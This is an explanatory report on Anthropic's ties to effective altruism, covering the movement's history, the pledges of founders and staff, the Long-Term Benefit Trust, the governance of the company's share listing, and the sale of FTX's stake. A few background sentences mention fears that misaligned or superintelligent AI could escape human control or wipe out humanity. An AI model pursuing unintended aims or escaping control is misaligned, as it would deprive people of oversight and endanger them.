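# Anthropic's reputation as the AI company of effective altruism

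## Background: Anthropic, effective altruism and FTX

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude models. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money and time do the most good. Journalists and competitors associate Anthropic with the movement more often than they do any other leading AI developer. By 2026, officials in the Trump administration were accusing the company of ties to it.

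### Anthropic

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group; he is now chief executive and she is president. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the founders were concerned that OpenAI, under Sam Altman, was not on a path to develop AI safely. Anthropic launched Claude in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, and the two companies have competed closely since.

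OpenAI and Anthropic, like Google DeepMind, are frontier labs, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. Much of the later criticism starts from the obvious oddity of people who think a technology is dangerous founding another company to build it. The usual defence is that somebody will build it anyway, so it is better to have careful people at the front. An editorial from The Economist, which Hindustan Times ran in India as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, attributed that belief to the effective altruists who helped start OpenAI and Anthropic. It added that they had probably sped up AI progress by creating more labs, and so more competition.

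Anthropic is legally a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, though finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026) says management must do so. The purpose in the company's 2021 certificate, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement, an aim people can share without being effective altruists.

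Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. A company that sells shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus describing its owners, governance and risks, so readers can now check Anthropic's reputation against that document as well as press reports and podcasts.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism's intellectual roots go back to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He wrote *Famine, Affluence and Morality* late in 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. Singer argued from the premises that suffering and death from lack of food are bad, and that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it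 ruins their clothes.

The second premise is more demanding than it sounds. It makes no exception for distance, so a refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim on us as a neighbour's child. It also makes no exception for cases where plenty of other people could help and don't. Singer concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that it is wrong to spend the money on new clothes one doesn't need.

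Most readers first object that Singer's principle is too demanding. Singer answered in his 1972 essay that how people ordinarily judge such things has no bearing on whether his conclusion is true, and that a critic must reject the principle or find a fault in the reasoning. He also offered a weaker version, which requires us to give up only things of no moral significance, and he thought even this would change rich societies fundamentally.

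The essay left open where the money should go. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit their jobs in finance to research that question. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, they belonged to a group of eight friends who had been trying to choose charities in their spare time, but charities rarely published useful information about whether their work succeeded, and the private foundations the friends approached refused to share what they knew. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld raised $300,000 from former coworkers and founded GiveWell, which researches how much good charities do and recommends the most effective. Existing attempts to evaluate charities concentrated on overheads and executive pay, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman told the news agency AFP in an explainer that ran in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

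Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members promise at least 10% of their income to effective charities. It had 64 members after a year. By 2019 more than 3,500 people had taken the pledge, according to *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019). The movement got its name only on 3 December 2011, when seventeen people setting up an umbrella organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, chose the term.

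MacAskill defines effective altruism as an intellectual project and a practical one. The intellectual project is to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, where "good" provisionally means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The practical project is to act on the answers. This definition leaves out Singer's duty and does not specify how much anyone should give up. MacAskill reports that in a 2015 survey, 80% of the movement's leaders wanted the definition not to mention sacrifice. The wider membership seems closer to Singer's view. When a 2017 survey asked 1,843 members whether they thought of effective altruism more as an opportunity or as an obligation, 56.5% chose duty or obligation and 37.7% chose opportunity. The survey was open to anyone, so these figures are only suggestive.

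This definition is awkward for a dispute about who is an effective altruist, because a project has no creed to sign and, apart from the pledge, little formal membership. Someone can accept most of the movement's conclusions, work in its favourite fields and marry someone in it, yet still decline the name. Scribner (2026) pointed out in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. AFP described Dario Amodei's personal and professional circle as entwined with the movement. Both statements can be true, and much of the dispute comes from people treating one as a refutation of the other.

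### How AI risk came into it

Effective altruists now work mainly on global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risks. The philosopher Richard Chappell, himself a proponent, told AFP that the work on catastrophic risks is the most controversial. MacAskill's tally of the movement's achievements in 2016 covers all three causes: bednets that protected 6.5 million children from malaria, 360 million hens spared from cages, and "significant impetus and support" for technical AI safety as a mainstream field of research. The tally comes from one of the movement's founders, but it shows that effective altruists supported AI safety years before Anthropic existed.

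Longtermism is one of the ideas that led effective altruists from malaria to AI. It is the view, held by part of the movement, that protecting future generations is a leading moral priority. MacAskill coined the word in 2017, according to The Conversation. The argument extends Singer's point about distance in space to distance in time. It holds that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be a huge number of them, and that some of what we do now predictably affects whether they get to live and how well. If so, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) is more pressing than almost anything else.

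Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives in expectation. MacAskill told the political theorist Yascha Mounk in a published interview, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that a few thousand dollars can save a child's life today. At that price, saving a million lives would cost several billion dollars. By this reasoning, anyone who could buy the one-in-a-million reduction for less would do better to buy it than to pay for bednets.

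Nobody has measured a one-in-a-million change in the probability of extinction, and the trillion is a guess too. The Economist's leader in the Hindustan Times made this objection, and added that extinction is so terrible that in crude moral arithmetic even a small chance of it outweighs the needs of people alive now. This is a serious problem for longtermism, but less of a problem for worrying about AI. A person who thinks that AI has a substantial chance of killing everybody within a few decades can find this alarming because of the eight billion people already alive, without counting future people.

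The other route was social, through the rationalists, an online community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They share the effective altruists' taste for evidence and probabilities, and the two movements' memberships overlap heavily. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could wipe out humanity. The central fear is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

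*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes adherents gravitating to jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could both advance humanity and do it great harm. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner), four years before the Amodeis and their colleagues founded Anthropic. Anthropic's main rival therefore has connections with effective altruism too, and if Anthropic is distinctive, it is because it has more of them or closer ones.

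Fear of AI also isn't much of a test of whether someone is an effective altruist. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and very few of them can be effective altruists.

### FTX and the OpenAI board

Until late 2022 the movement's most famous member was Sam Bankman-Fried, an American who ran FTX, an exchange where customers bought and sold cryptocurrencies. He said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, a career the movement had encouraged, and he put some of the money into causes it favoured. He was also an early investor in Anthropic. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay, because Bankman-Fried had let his own trading firm, Alameda Research, use billions of dollars of their money. FTX went bankrupt within days, a jury later convicted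 him of fraud, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The movement lost a major donor, but the harm to its reputation was greater, because its best-known member, who talked about maximising the good, had stolen from his customers. Critics asked whether the philosophy had helped him excuse the theft. MacAskill's definition does not license theft, and the principles that the Centre for Effective Altruism published alongside its own definition include integrity. Still, judging acts by their total results gives rules such as keeping promises less weight than most people give them, and after FTX this was a practical concern as well as an academic one.

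Effective altruism's reputation suffered again a year later, in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Some of the directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism, and many in Silicon Valley blamed the movement for what happened, although the board had not given AI safety as its reason.

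### The people and the question

Dario Amodei is Anthropic's main public voice, through long essays and interviews about what AI may do, while Daniela Amodei speaks more often about the business. Jack Clark, another co-founder, was formerly OpenAI's policy director and now argues Anthropic's case on regulation. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy after GiveWell, left in April 2024 and later joined Anthropic. He is married to Daniela Amodei.

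The critics include some powerful people. David Sacks, a technology investor and co-host of the *All-In* podcast, was the White House's AI "czar" for the first year of President Trump's second term. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that he still advises the president from outside the White House and co-chairs Trump's science council. Pete Hegseth is the secretary of defense, and Emil Michael is his under secretary for research and engineering. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and ran it for 33 years. He was its chief executive when he made the remarks discussed here, but *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as company appoints Colette Kress interim CEO* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports that he resigned in November 2026.

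Everyone on this list has interests of their own. Huang had chips to sell, Sacks had a policy of light regulation to defend, and Hegseth and Michael were in a dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models. Anthropic has a product and a public image to protect. These interests don't make any of them wrong, but a statement from the company or a post from an opponent shows only what that party says, and a disputed fact needs other evidence.

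The label "the effective altruism company" combines several claims. Whether an employee took a pledge or a fund bought shares is a matter of record. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic's warnings about AI come from the movement's philosophy, or whether the company asks for regulation in order to hold back its competitors. Those are inferences about motive, and two people who agree on every document can still disagree about them. The questions are therefore which parts of the reputation are accurate, which are inference, and how the reputation has affected Anthropic's business and its influence in Washington.

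## What ties Anthropic to effective altruism

The argument about Anthropic's ties to effective altruism involves five possible kinds of connection. People at Anthropic may call themselves effective altruists, or be connected to the movement through marriages, former jobs and pledges. The movement's donors may have funded Anthropic, and its leading figures may help govern the company. Anthropic and the movement may also share beliefs. The evidence for these ties ranges from a public register of names to guesses about what people think.

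### What its people call themselves

Ben Mann, who left OpenAI for Anthropic during Anthropic's first year, published a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calls him a co-founder, but according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), the company's prospectus names seven other people as the co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. If Mann counts, at least one founder has publicly identified as an effective altruist; without him, the case that any founder has done so is much weaker. He also wrote the post two years before Anthropic existed and may have changed his mind since.

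Some other employees publicly call themselves effective altruists, while Daniela Amodei has declined the label. Nobody has surveyed the staff, so these statements tie some individuals to effective altruism but are weak evidence about the company as a whole.

### Pledges, marriages and careers

The Giving What We Can pledge is easier to check, because the organisation publishes its members' names in the order they joined. Peter Singer is number 16. Dario Amodei is number 43, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). He signed in 2010, when he was a graduate student, and said that giving away a significant part of his income was fundamental to his mission of making the world better. The Greek news site Madata, retelling a Wall Street Journal report, also places him on the list. Amodei explained publicly how he had directed a $10,000 donation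 to VillageReach, which works to improve access to vaccines.

The pledge that Amodei signed concerned poverty in developing countries. Giving What We Can broadened the wording to improving the lives of others only in 2014, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). Members could then count gifts for animal welfare or for reducing catastrophic risks. His signature is therefore good evidence that he took Singer's argument about the poor seriously eleven years before he co-founded Anthropic, but it is no evidence of what he then thought about AI.

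Two more founders, Clark and Brown, have signed the pledge. Brown runs the company's computing. Amanda Askell, who wrote the principles meant to guide Claude's behaviour and was formerly married to William MacAskill, has also signed, as have Avital Balwit, Dario Amodei's chief of staff, and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Another signatory, Jacob Coxon, left the company and has warned that superintelligence could escape human control, so people who sign the pledge can evidently hold different views of Anthropic.

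The Wall Street Journal found that at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees had signed the pledge, according to Infobae, although Madata says those 50 include investors. The Financial Times found more than 60 current and former employees who had signed, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, so both counts come to roughly one signatory for every hundred staff, and somewhat fewer if former employees are excluded. But both counts are minimums, and Transformer thinks dozens more employees have almost certainly signed, and possibly hundreds.

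One in a hundred people at Anthropic has signed the pledge, compared with about one in 700,000 worldwide, where it has only about 11,500 signatories. Signatories are therefore thousands of times more common at Anthropic than in the world at large. That comparison makes the critics' case look stronger than it is, since the pledge started at Oxford and appeals to well-paid graduates everywhere. A fair comparison would look at similar engineers at similar companies, but nobody has published one. Signatories are more common at the top of the company, where three of the seven founders have signed.

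Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs combined. They made up about 0.6% of Anthropic's staff, based on a headcount of 5,300, though the company was probably smaller in February. Three of them were recruiters, who presumably came to hire. The location also favoured Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, over DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But the gap is too big to be explained by the recruiters and the location.

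Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, was once Dario Amodei's roommate and shared a home with both siblings while he and Daniela were engaged. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 as a "member of technical staff" under Kaplan, the chief science officer. The company did not announce the hire, and Mathews and Goldman (2025) broke the news a month later in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, after Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn profile.

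Karnofsky's work at Anthropic is better evidence than his marriage. Karnofsky, who built GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, was hired to help with the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's central safety document, which sets rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models. He led the development of the version that Anthropic announced in February 2026. Of all the personal ties, this one has the most obvious bearing on what Anthropic does.

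### Who paid for the company

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first investment round, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and has since donated heavily to work on existential risk, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the biggest funder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also took part. FTX later invested $500 million.

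The movement's donors helped fund Anthropic at the start by buying shares rather than making grants. A shareholder can sell at a profit and has a reason to want the company to grow, whatever they think about the risks.

The early investors' money is now a tiny part of what Anthropic has raised. The total had reached $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to the prospectus, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter, thezvi. The 2021 round is less than a tenth of one percent of that, and adding FTX's investment brings the share to a little under half a percent. These percentages understate the early investors' importance, because they bought when shares were cheap, and a company with no product cannot easily raise its first hundred million dollars from people who don't share its worries. But Anthropic has since raised more than a thousand times the amount of the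 2021 round and no longer depends on them.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and the directors choose the chief executive, so everyone has a reason to care about the share price. Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this works badly when a company's decisions can greatly harm outsiders, who have no vote. It therefore gave some of the votes to people with nothing to gain from the share price.

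The Trust alone holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Their number was to grow with time and with the money Anthropic raised, reaching a majority of the board within four years. The Trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. The 2021 investment documents included an early version of this arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, and the present form dates from 2023.

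Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have picked their own successors in consultation with the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, own no Anthropic stock and receive pay only for their time.

| Trustee | Post when appointed | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
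| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January to August 2026 |
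| Ben Bernanke | Brookings Institution; former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | Since October 2026 |

At least four of the Trust's original five trustees had links to effective altruism. Robinson became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism and stayed on the Trust while he ran it. Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell, Bahl's charity had received GiveWell's support for years, and Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy. In 2023 it was fair to say that effective altruists dominated the Trust, though it had hardly any power yet.

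Robinson and Bahl left the Trust in January 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced their departure along with the appointment of Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. Cuéllar left the Trust in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer. Stubbs took one of the two empty seats in October, leaving the other vacant (Kahn, 2026). Of the four trustees after that appointment, only Shah had worked for an effective altruism organisation.

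While Robinson and Bahl were still serving, the Trust added Fontaine, a national security expert, as a trustee. It also put Jay Kreps, the head of a software company, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, on Anthropic's board. Because trustees choose their own successors, they could have tried to preserve the movement's hold on the company for decades, but they didn't use their power that way. Outsiders can't tell how much these choices reflected the trustees' own preferences and how much they reflected the company's advice.

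Some people who worry about AI think the Trust is now weaker on AI safety. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, observed before Stubbs joined that the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but covered the loss of human control over AI less well. He made a partial exception for Bernanke, who endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence. Mowshowitz likewise sees the Trust as a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

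### What the founders kept

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, which by Kingston's count left three directors appointed by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. The arrangement in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, restores the majority by having the Trust elect four of the seven directors.

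The founders have the decisive vote on the other three seats. Their company, Founder LLC, holds the only share of Class F stock, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters however many ordinary shares exist. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, and a majority decides, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the three seats. Only three founders have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. There is no reason to expect them to always vote together, and even if they did, they would need a fourth vote.

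The Trust's directors still hold a four-to-three majority on the board, so on paper they could replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss him itself. It would have to persuade its directors to do so, or remove them and appoint others who would.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also amend the Trust arrangement over the trustees' objections, under a "failsafe" its designers described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The required supermajority rises over time. A paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but identified this provision as a difference between them because Anthropic's investors could use it to end the arrangement.

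According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust after the listing. Employees have their own class of stock, Class E, which carries votes only on special matters, and almost all of an employee's voting weight depends on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The employees who have pledged the most therefore have the most say, and some of them are presumably effective altruists, though plenty of people give to charity without being one.

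The Trust is meant to check Anthropic's management, but it has also helped give one of the managers a say in who joins the board. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

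Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, worried that an agreement like this could easily leave the trustees with no practical power, even if nobody intended it. The prospectus resolves part of that worry because it discloses the Trust's seats. It doesn't show whether the trustees would ever defy the founders, and they have had no public occasion to. Their position should get stronger with time, because the founders' special share starts to lapse once two or fewer founders or their successors remain. After that, the Trust will be the most powerful body in the company.

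### Shared beliefs

Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei became friends as doctoral students, on a drive to an event for fellowship holders. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes a talk in which Kaplan recalled that they spent the drive discussing how to properly research which charities "could do the most good". Neither had money to give away at the time, but the question they discussed is very close to MacAskill's definition of effective altruism.

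The resemblance continued after they founded the company. According to Infobae, many early employees believed that developing AI safely was the most important thing they could do with their careers. Choosing a career by how much good it does is characteristic of effective altruists. When Anthropic explained the Trust in 2023, it listed "fundamental threats to humanity" among AI's possible effects on outsiders. One of the company's stated values is to make decisions that maximise good outcomes for humanity in the long run, which is close to longtermism. Anthropic also hired a researcher to study the welfare of AI models when few people outside the movement took the subject seriously.

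However, it is hard to say which of these beliefs belong to the movement. Someone who knew nothing about effective altruism could accept the case for the Trust, which rests on externalities, the costs that a transaction imposes on third parties. Anthropic's own examples were pollution and the risks that banks create for the financial system.

Effective altruists disagree about the belief that best explains Anthropic's existence. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that the company thought leading on safety required building advanced models, because theory and papers weren't enough. Some of the people most afraid of AI think this is a terrible mistake. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of frontier models, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".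 Her charge is unproven, but it shows how little we can infer about someone's opinion of Anthropic from the movement's beliefs.

Shared belief is a real and important tie, because leaders who already think like effective altruists don't need instructions from anyone. It is also the hardest tie to measure. Mowshowitz found only brief mention of existential risk in the prospectus.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

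OpenAI once had ties to effective altruism that were closer in some respects than Anthropic's. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's central institutions, gave OpenAI a reported $30 million grant, whereas Tallinn and Moskovitz bought shares in Anthropic. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Later the board included Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley, who was also on the board of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. In November 2023 they were two of the six directors on a board with full legal authority over the company, which gave them more formal power than any trustee of Anthropic has had.

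OpenAI has since lost much of its connection to effective altruism. Toner and McCauley left the board after its attempt to remove Sam Altman failed. Most of the personal connections had ended earlier, when the Amodeis and their colleagues left to found Anthropic. Both Amodeis worked at OpenAI during Karnofsky's years on its board, and they now run Anthropic. OpenAI's former ties to effective altruism and Anthropic's current ones therefore largely involve the same people.

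Google DeepMind has the weakest ties to effective altruism of the three labs. Tallinn was an early investor there too, before Google bought it in 2014, and some of its safety researchers are active in the movement. But DeepMind belongs to Google, and no figure from the movement has a formal role in governing it. The labs are hard to tell apart by their beliefs. Altman, Dario Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

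Among AI companies, Anthropic therefore has the strongest ties to effective altruism through its people, by a wide margin. It also has the strongest through early investment, if FTX's money counts as the movement's. In governance, OpenAI had the stronger tie until late 2023, and Anthropic has the stronger one today mainly because OpenAI's has disappeared. Nobody has shown that effective altruism makes Anthropic's leaders fear AI more than their rivals, who fear it for other reasons.

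### Links and control

None of this shows that effective altruists control Anthropic. To show that, a critic would need a case where someone acting for the movement got the company to do something it would not otherwise have done. The best place to look would be Robinson's time on the Trust, when he headed the Centre for Effective Altruism and had a formal role in choosing Anthropic's directors. But he had one vote among several, and the directors the Trust is known to have chosen in those years came from software and television.

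The small pool of researchers available to hire may also explain many of the links. Before 2021 few people worked on misalignment, and effective altruists had funded or recruited a good share of them. Any company hiring these researchers would have ended up with a lot of effective altruists, whether or not it cared about their philosophy. This could explain much of the conference list, but not Dario Amodei's pledge or his sister's marriage.

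Anthropic can also influence the nonprofits that might review its work. Its policy now recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and many of the candidates are nonprofits that depend on donations. Transformer reports that Karnofsky has acknowledged on LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for these groups. The policy says that reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a nonprofit that hopes for donations from Anthropic's employees might satisfy that rule and still be reluctant to criticise the company.

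## The FTX stake and its sale

Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied about 70% of the money Anthropic raised in its first two funding rounds. The first round raised $124 million. The second, Series B, raised $580 million in 2022, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*, and $500 million of that came from Bankman-Fried's companies. Critics can charge that FTX bought influence over Anthropic, that Anthropic kept stolen money, and that its founders showed poor judgement in taking it. All three charges depend on the details of the purchase and the later sale, many of which are in court filings.

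### The purchase

News reports usually date the investment to 2021. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2023), which prosecuted Bankman-Fried, dated it to April 2022 in a letter to the trial judge. Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), the contract for the later sale of the shares, explains the discrepancy. It lists an "M-SAFE" dated 5 October 2021 and amendments to the underlying purchase agreement dated 4 March and 27 April 2022. A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, is a contract in which an investor pays a start-up now and receives shares when it next raises money. So Bankman-Fried's side committed to the investment in October 2021, and the deal reached its final form in April 2022.

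Alameda Research Ventures, an arm of Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda Research, bought the stake, rather than FTX itself. It later changed its name to Clifton Bay Investments. People call the stake "the FTX stake" because FTX and Alameda went bankrupt together and the same managers sold both firms' assets.

The $500 million bought 13.56% of Anthropic. Anthropic then issued new shares to other investors, which diluted the stake held by Alameda's arm to 7.84% by January 2024 (PYMNTS's *Judge Approves FTX Proposal to Sell Stake in Anthropic* gives both figures). Many reports combine the original price with the later percentage and say that FTX paid $500 million for 8%. That would have valued Anthropic at more than $6 billion, but the actual valuation was about $3.7 billion.

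FTX's shares were probably non-voting, but this rests on press reports rather than a filing. Cryptonewz (2024) reported that the shares carried no votes, but it imprecisely called them "class B" shares. The sale agreement calls them Series B preferred stock and leaves shareholders' rights to Anthropic's corporate documents.

### The trial

When Bankman-Fried's trial opened in October 2023, Anthropic was trying to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion, and newspapers were suggesting that his shares in the company might help repay FTX's customers. This was awkward for the prosecution, because his lawyers wanted the jury to hear how much the shares were worth.

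The prosecutors asked Judge Lewis Kaplan to forbid this. They said they would present evidence that Bankman-Fried had paid for the shares with customers' deposits. They argued that the fraud was complete once he had misappropriated the money, so what happened to it afterwards was irrelevant, as was any belief he may have had that the investments would pay everyone back. They also pointed out that start-up valuations are speculative. Investors had valued FTX at about $18 billion in 2021 and $32 billion in 2022, and its shares were now worth nothing.

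Kaplan granted the request (CoinGape, *Judge Signs Major Order In Sam Bankman-Fried Lawsuit*), and the jury later convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts. His lawyers returned to the subject before his sentencing in March 2024, telling the court that the "money has always been available" (Unchained). Kaplan was unimpressed and compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who gambles his loot in Las Vegas and wins.

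In a November 2026 prison interview, reposted in HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*, Bankman-Fried still maintained that FTX had enough resources to avoid bankruptcy. His appeal had failed, and in September he had cited the Anthropic investment in a petition to the Supreme Court. John Ray, who ran the bankruptcy, replied that Bankman-Fried was leaving out that he had gambled with customers' money.

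The numbers also weaken Bankman-Fried's case. FTX was about $8 billion short when it collapsed. The estate sold the Anthropic shares for $1.34 billion, about a sixth of that, and took until 2024 to do so. The shares could not have covered withdrawals during a run that lasted a few days.

### The bankruptcy sale

FTX's bankruptcy estate, which was selling the failed company's assets to repay the people it owed, first tried to sell its Anthropic shares in June 2023. Semafor reported that the estate's bankers at Perella Weinberg were quietly offering investors hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of the shares, but the estate paused the sale after bidders had spent months examining Anthropic.

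The estate tried again in February 2024, when it asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to sell its stake by auction or private deal. According to Unchained, the estate wanted to sell while investors were enthusiastic about AI and before Anthropic raised more money and diluted the stake further. Its lawyers blacked out the price they hoped for, since publishing it could have discouraged higher offers.

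A group of customers objected that FTX had bought the shares with their money, which was close to what the prosecutors had alleged at the trial. If the shares belonged to those customers, the estate had no right to sell them and divide the proceeds among everyone FTX owed.

The two sides compromised before the judge ruled (ABI). According to Coinlive, David Adler, who spoke for some of the creditors at the hearing, was concerned that they would lose their rights, and a change in the order's wording addressed this. The sale could therefore go ahead without a ruling on who had owned the shares. Judge John Dorsey approved it on 22 February 2024, and the court entered the order a week later. The order let the estate sell the shares "free and clear", so customers couldn't later claim them from the buyers.

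### The buyers

On 22 March 2024 the estate agreed to sell 29,465,891 shares, about two thirds of its holding, to 24 buyers at $30.0045 a share.

| Buyer | Shares | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International Investment Company (Mubadala) | 16,664,167 | $500.0 million |
| Jane Street | 3,332,833 | $100.0 million |
| Fidelity funds | 1,499,775 | $45.0 million |
| HOF Capital | 999,850 | $30.0 million |
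| Craig Falls | 666,667 | $20.0 million |
| Ford Foundation | 166,641 | $5.0 million |
| Omidyar Network | 49,992 | $1.5 million |
| Nathan Cummings Foundation | 33,328 | $1.0 million |
| Sixteen others | 6,052,638 | $181.6 million |
| Total | 29,465,891 | $884.1 million |

Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, paid as much for its part of the stake as Bankman-Fried had paid for the whole. Jane Street is the trading firm where Bankman-Fried worked before he founded FTX. Falls, then its head of quantitative research, bought shares for himself.

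The contract favoured the estate. Buyers took the shares as they were and accepted that the seller might know things about Anthropic that it hadn't told them. Until the court approved the sale, the estate could keep looking for better offers, and a higher bidder could displace existing buyers unless they raised their offers.

In May and June the estate sold its remaining shares, about 15 million, for a little over $450 million, again about $30 each. Minfin's *FTX продала акции Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026) puts the total at about $1.34 billion. Alameda's arm had paid roughly $11 a share, so the estate received about 2.7 times what the shares had cost. Anthropic received none of this money.

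Anthropic had some say over the buyers. The sale agreement required Anthropic's consent to the transfers wherever the company's governing documents did. On the day of the March agreement, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as an investor, and one of CNBC's anonymous sources said that executives had cited national security (carried by Newsio as *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor*, 2024). According to PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*, Dario and Daniela Amodei had the right to challenge potential investors but took no part in the sale talks.

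The list of buyers is consistent with that report, since none is obviously Saudi. But several were vehicles that pool other people's money, and the agreement doesn't name their investors. It is also unclear what principle ruled out Saudi Arabia's money but allowed half a billion dollars from Abu Dhabi's government. There may be a good national security reason for treating the two differently, but Anthropic's executives didn't give one in CNBC's reporting.

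### What the stake would be worth now

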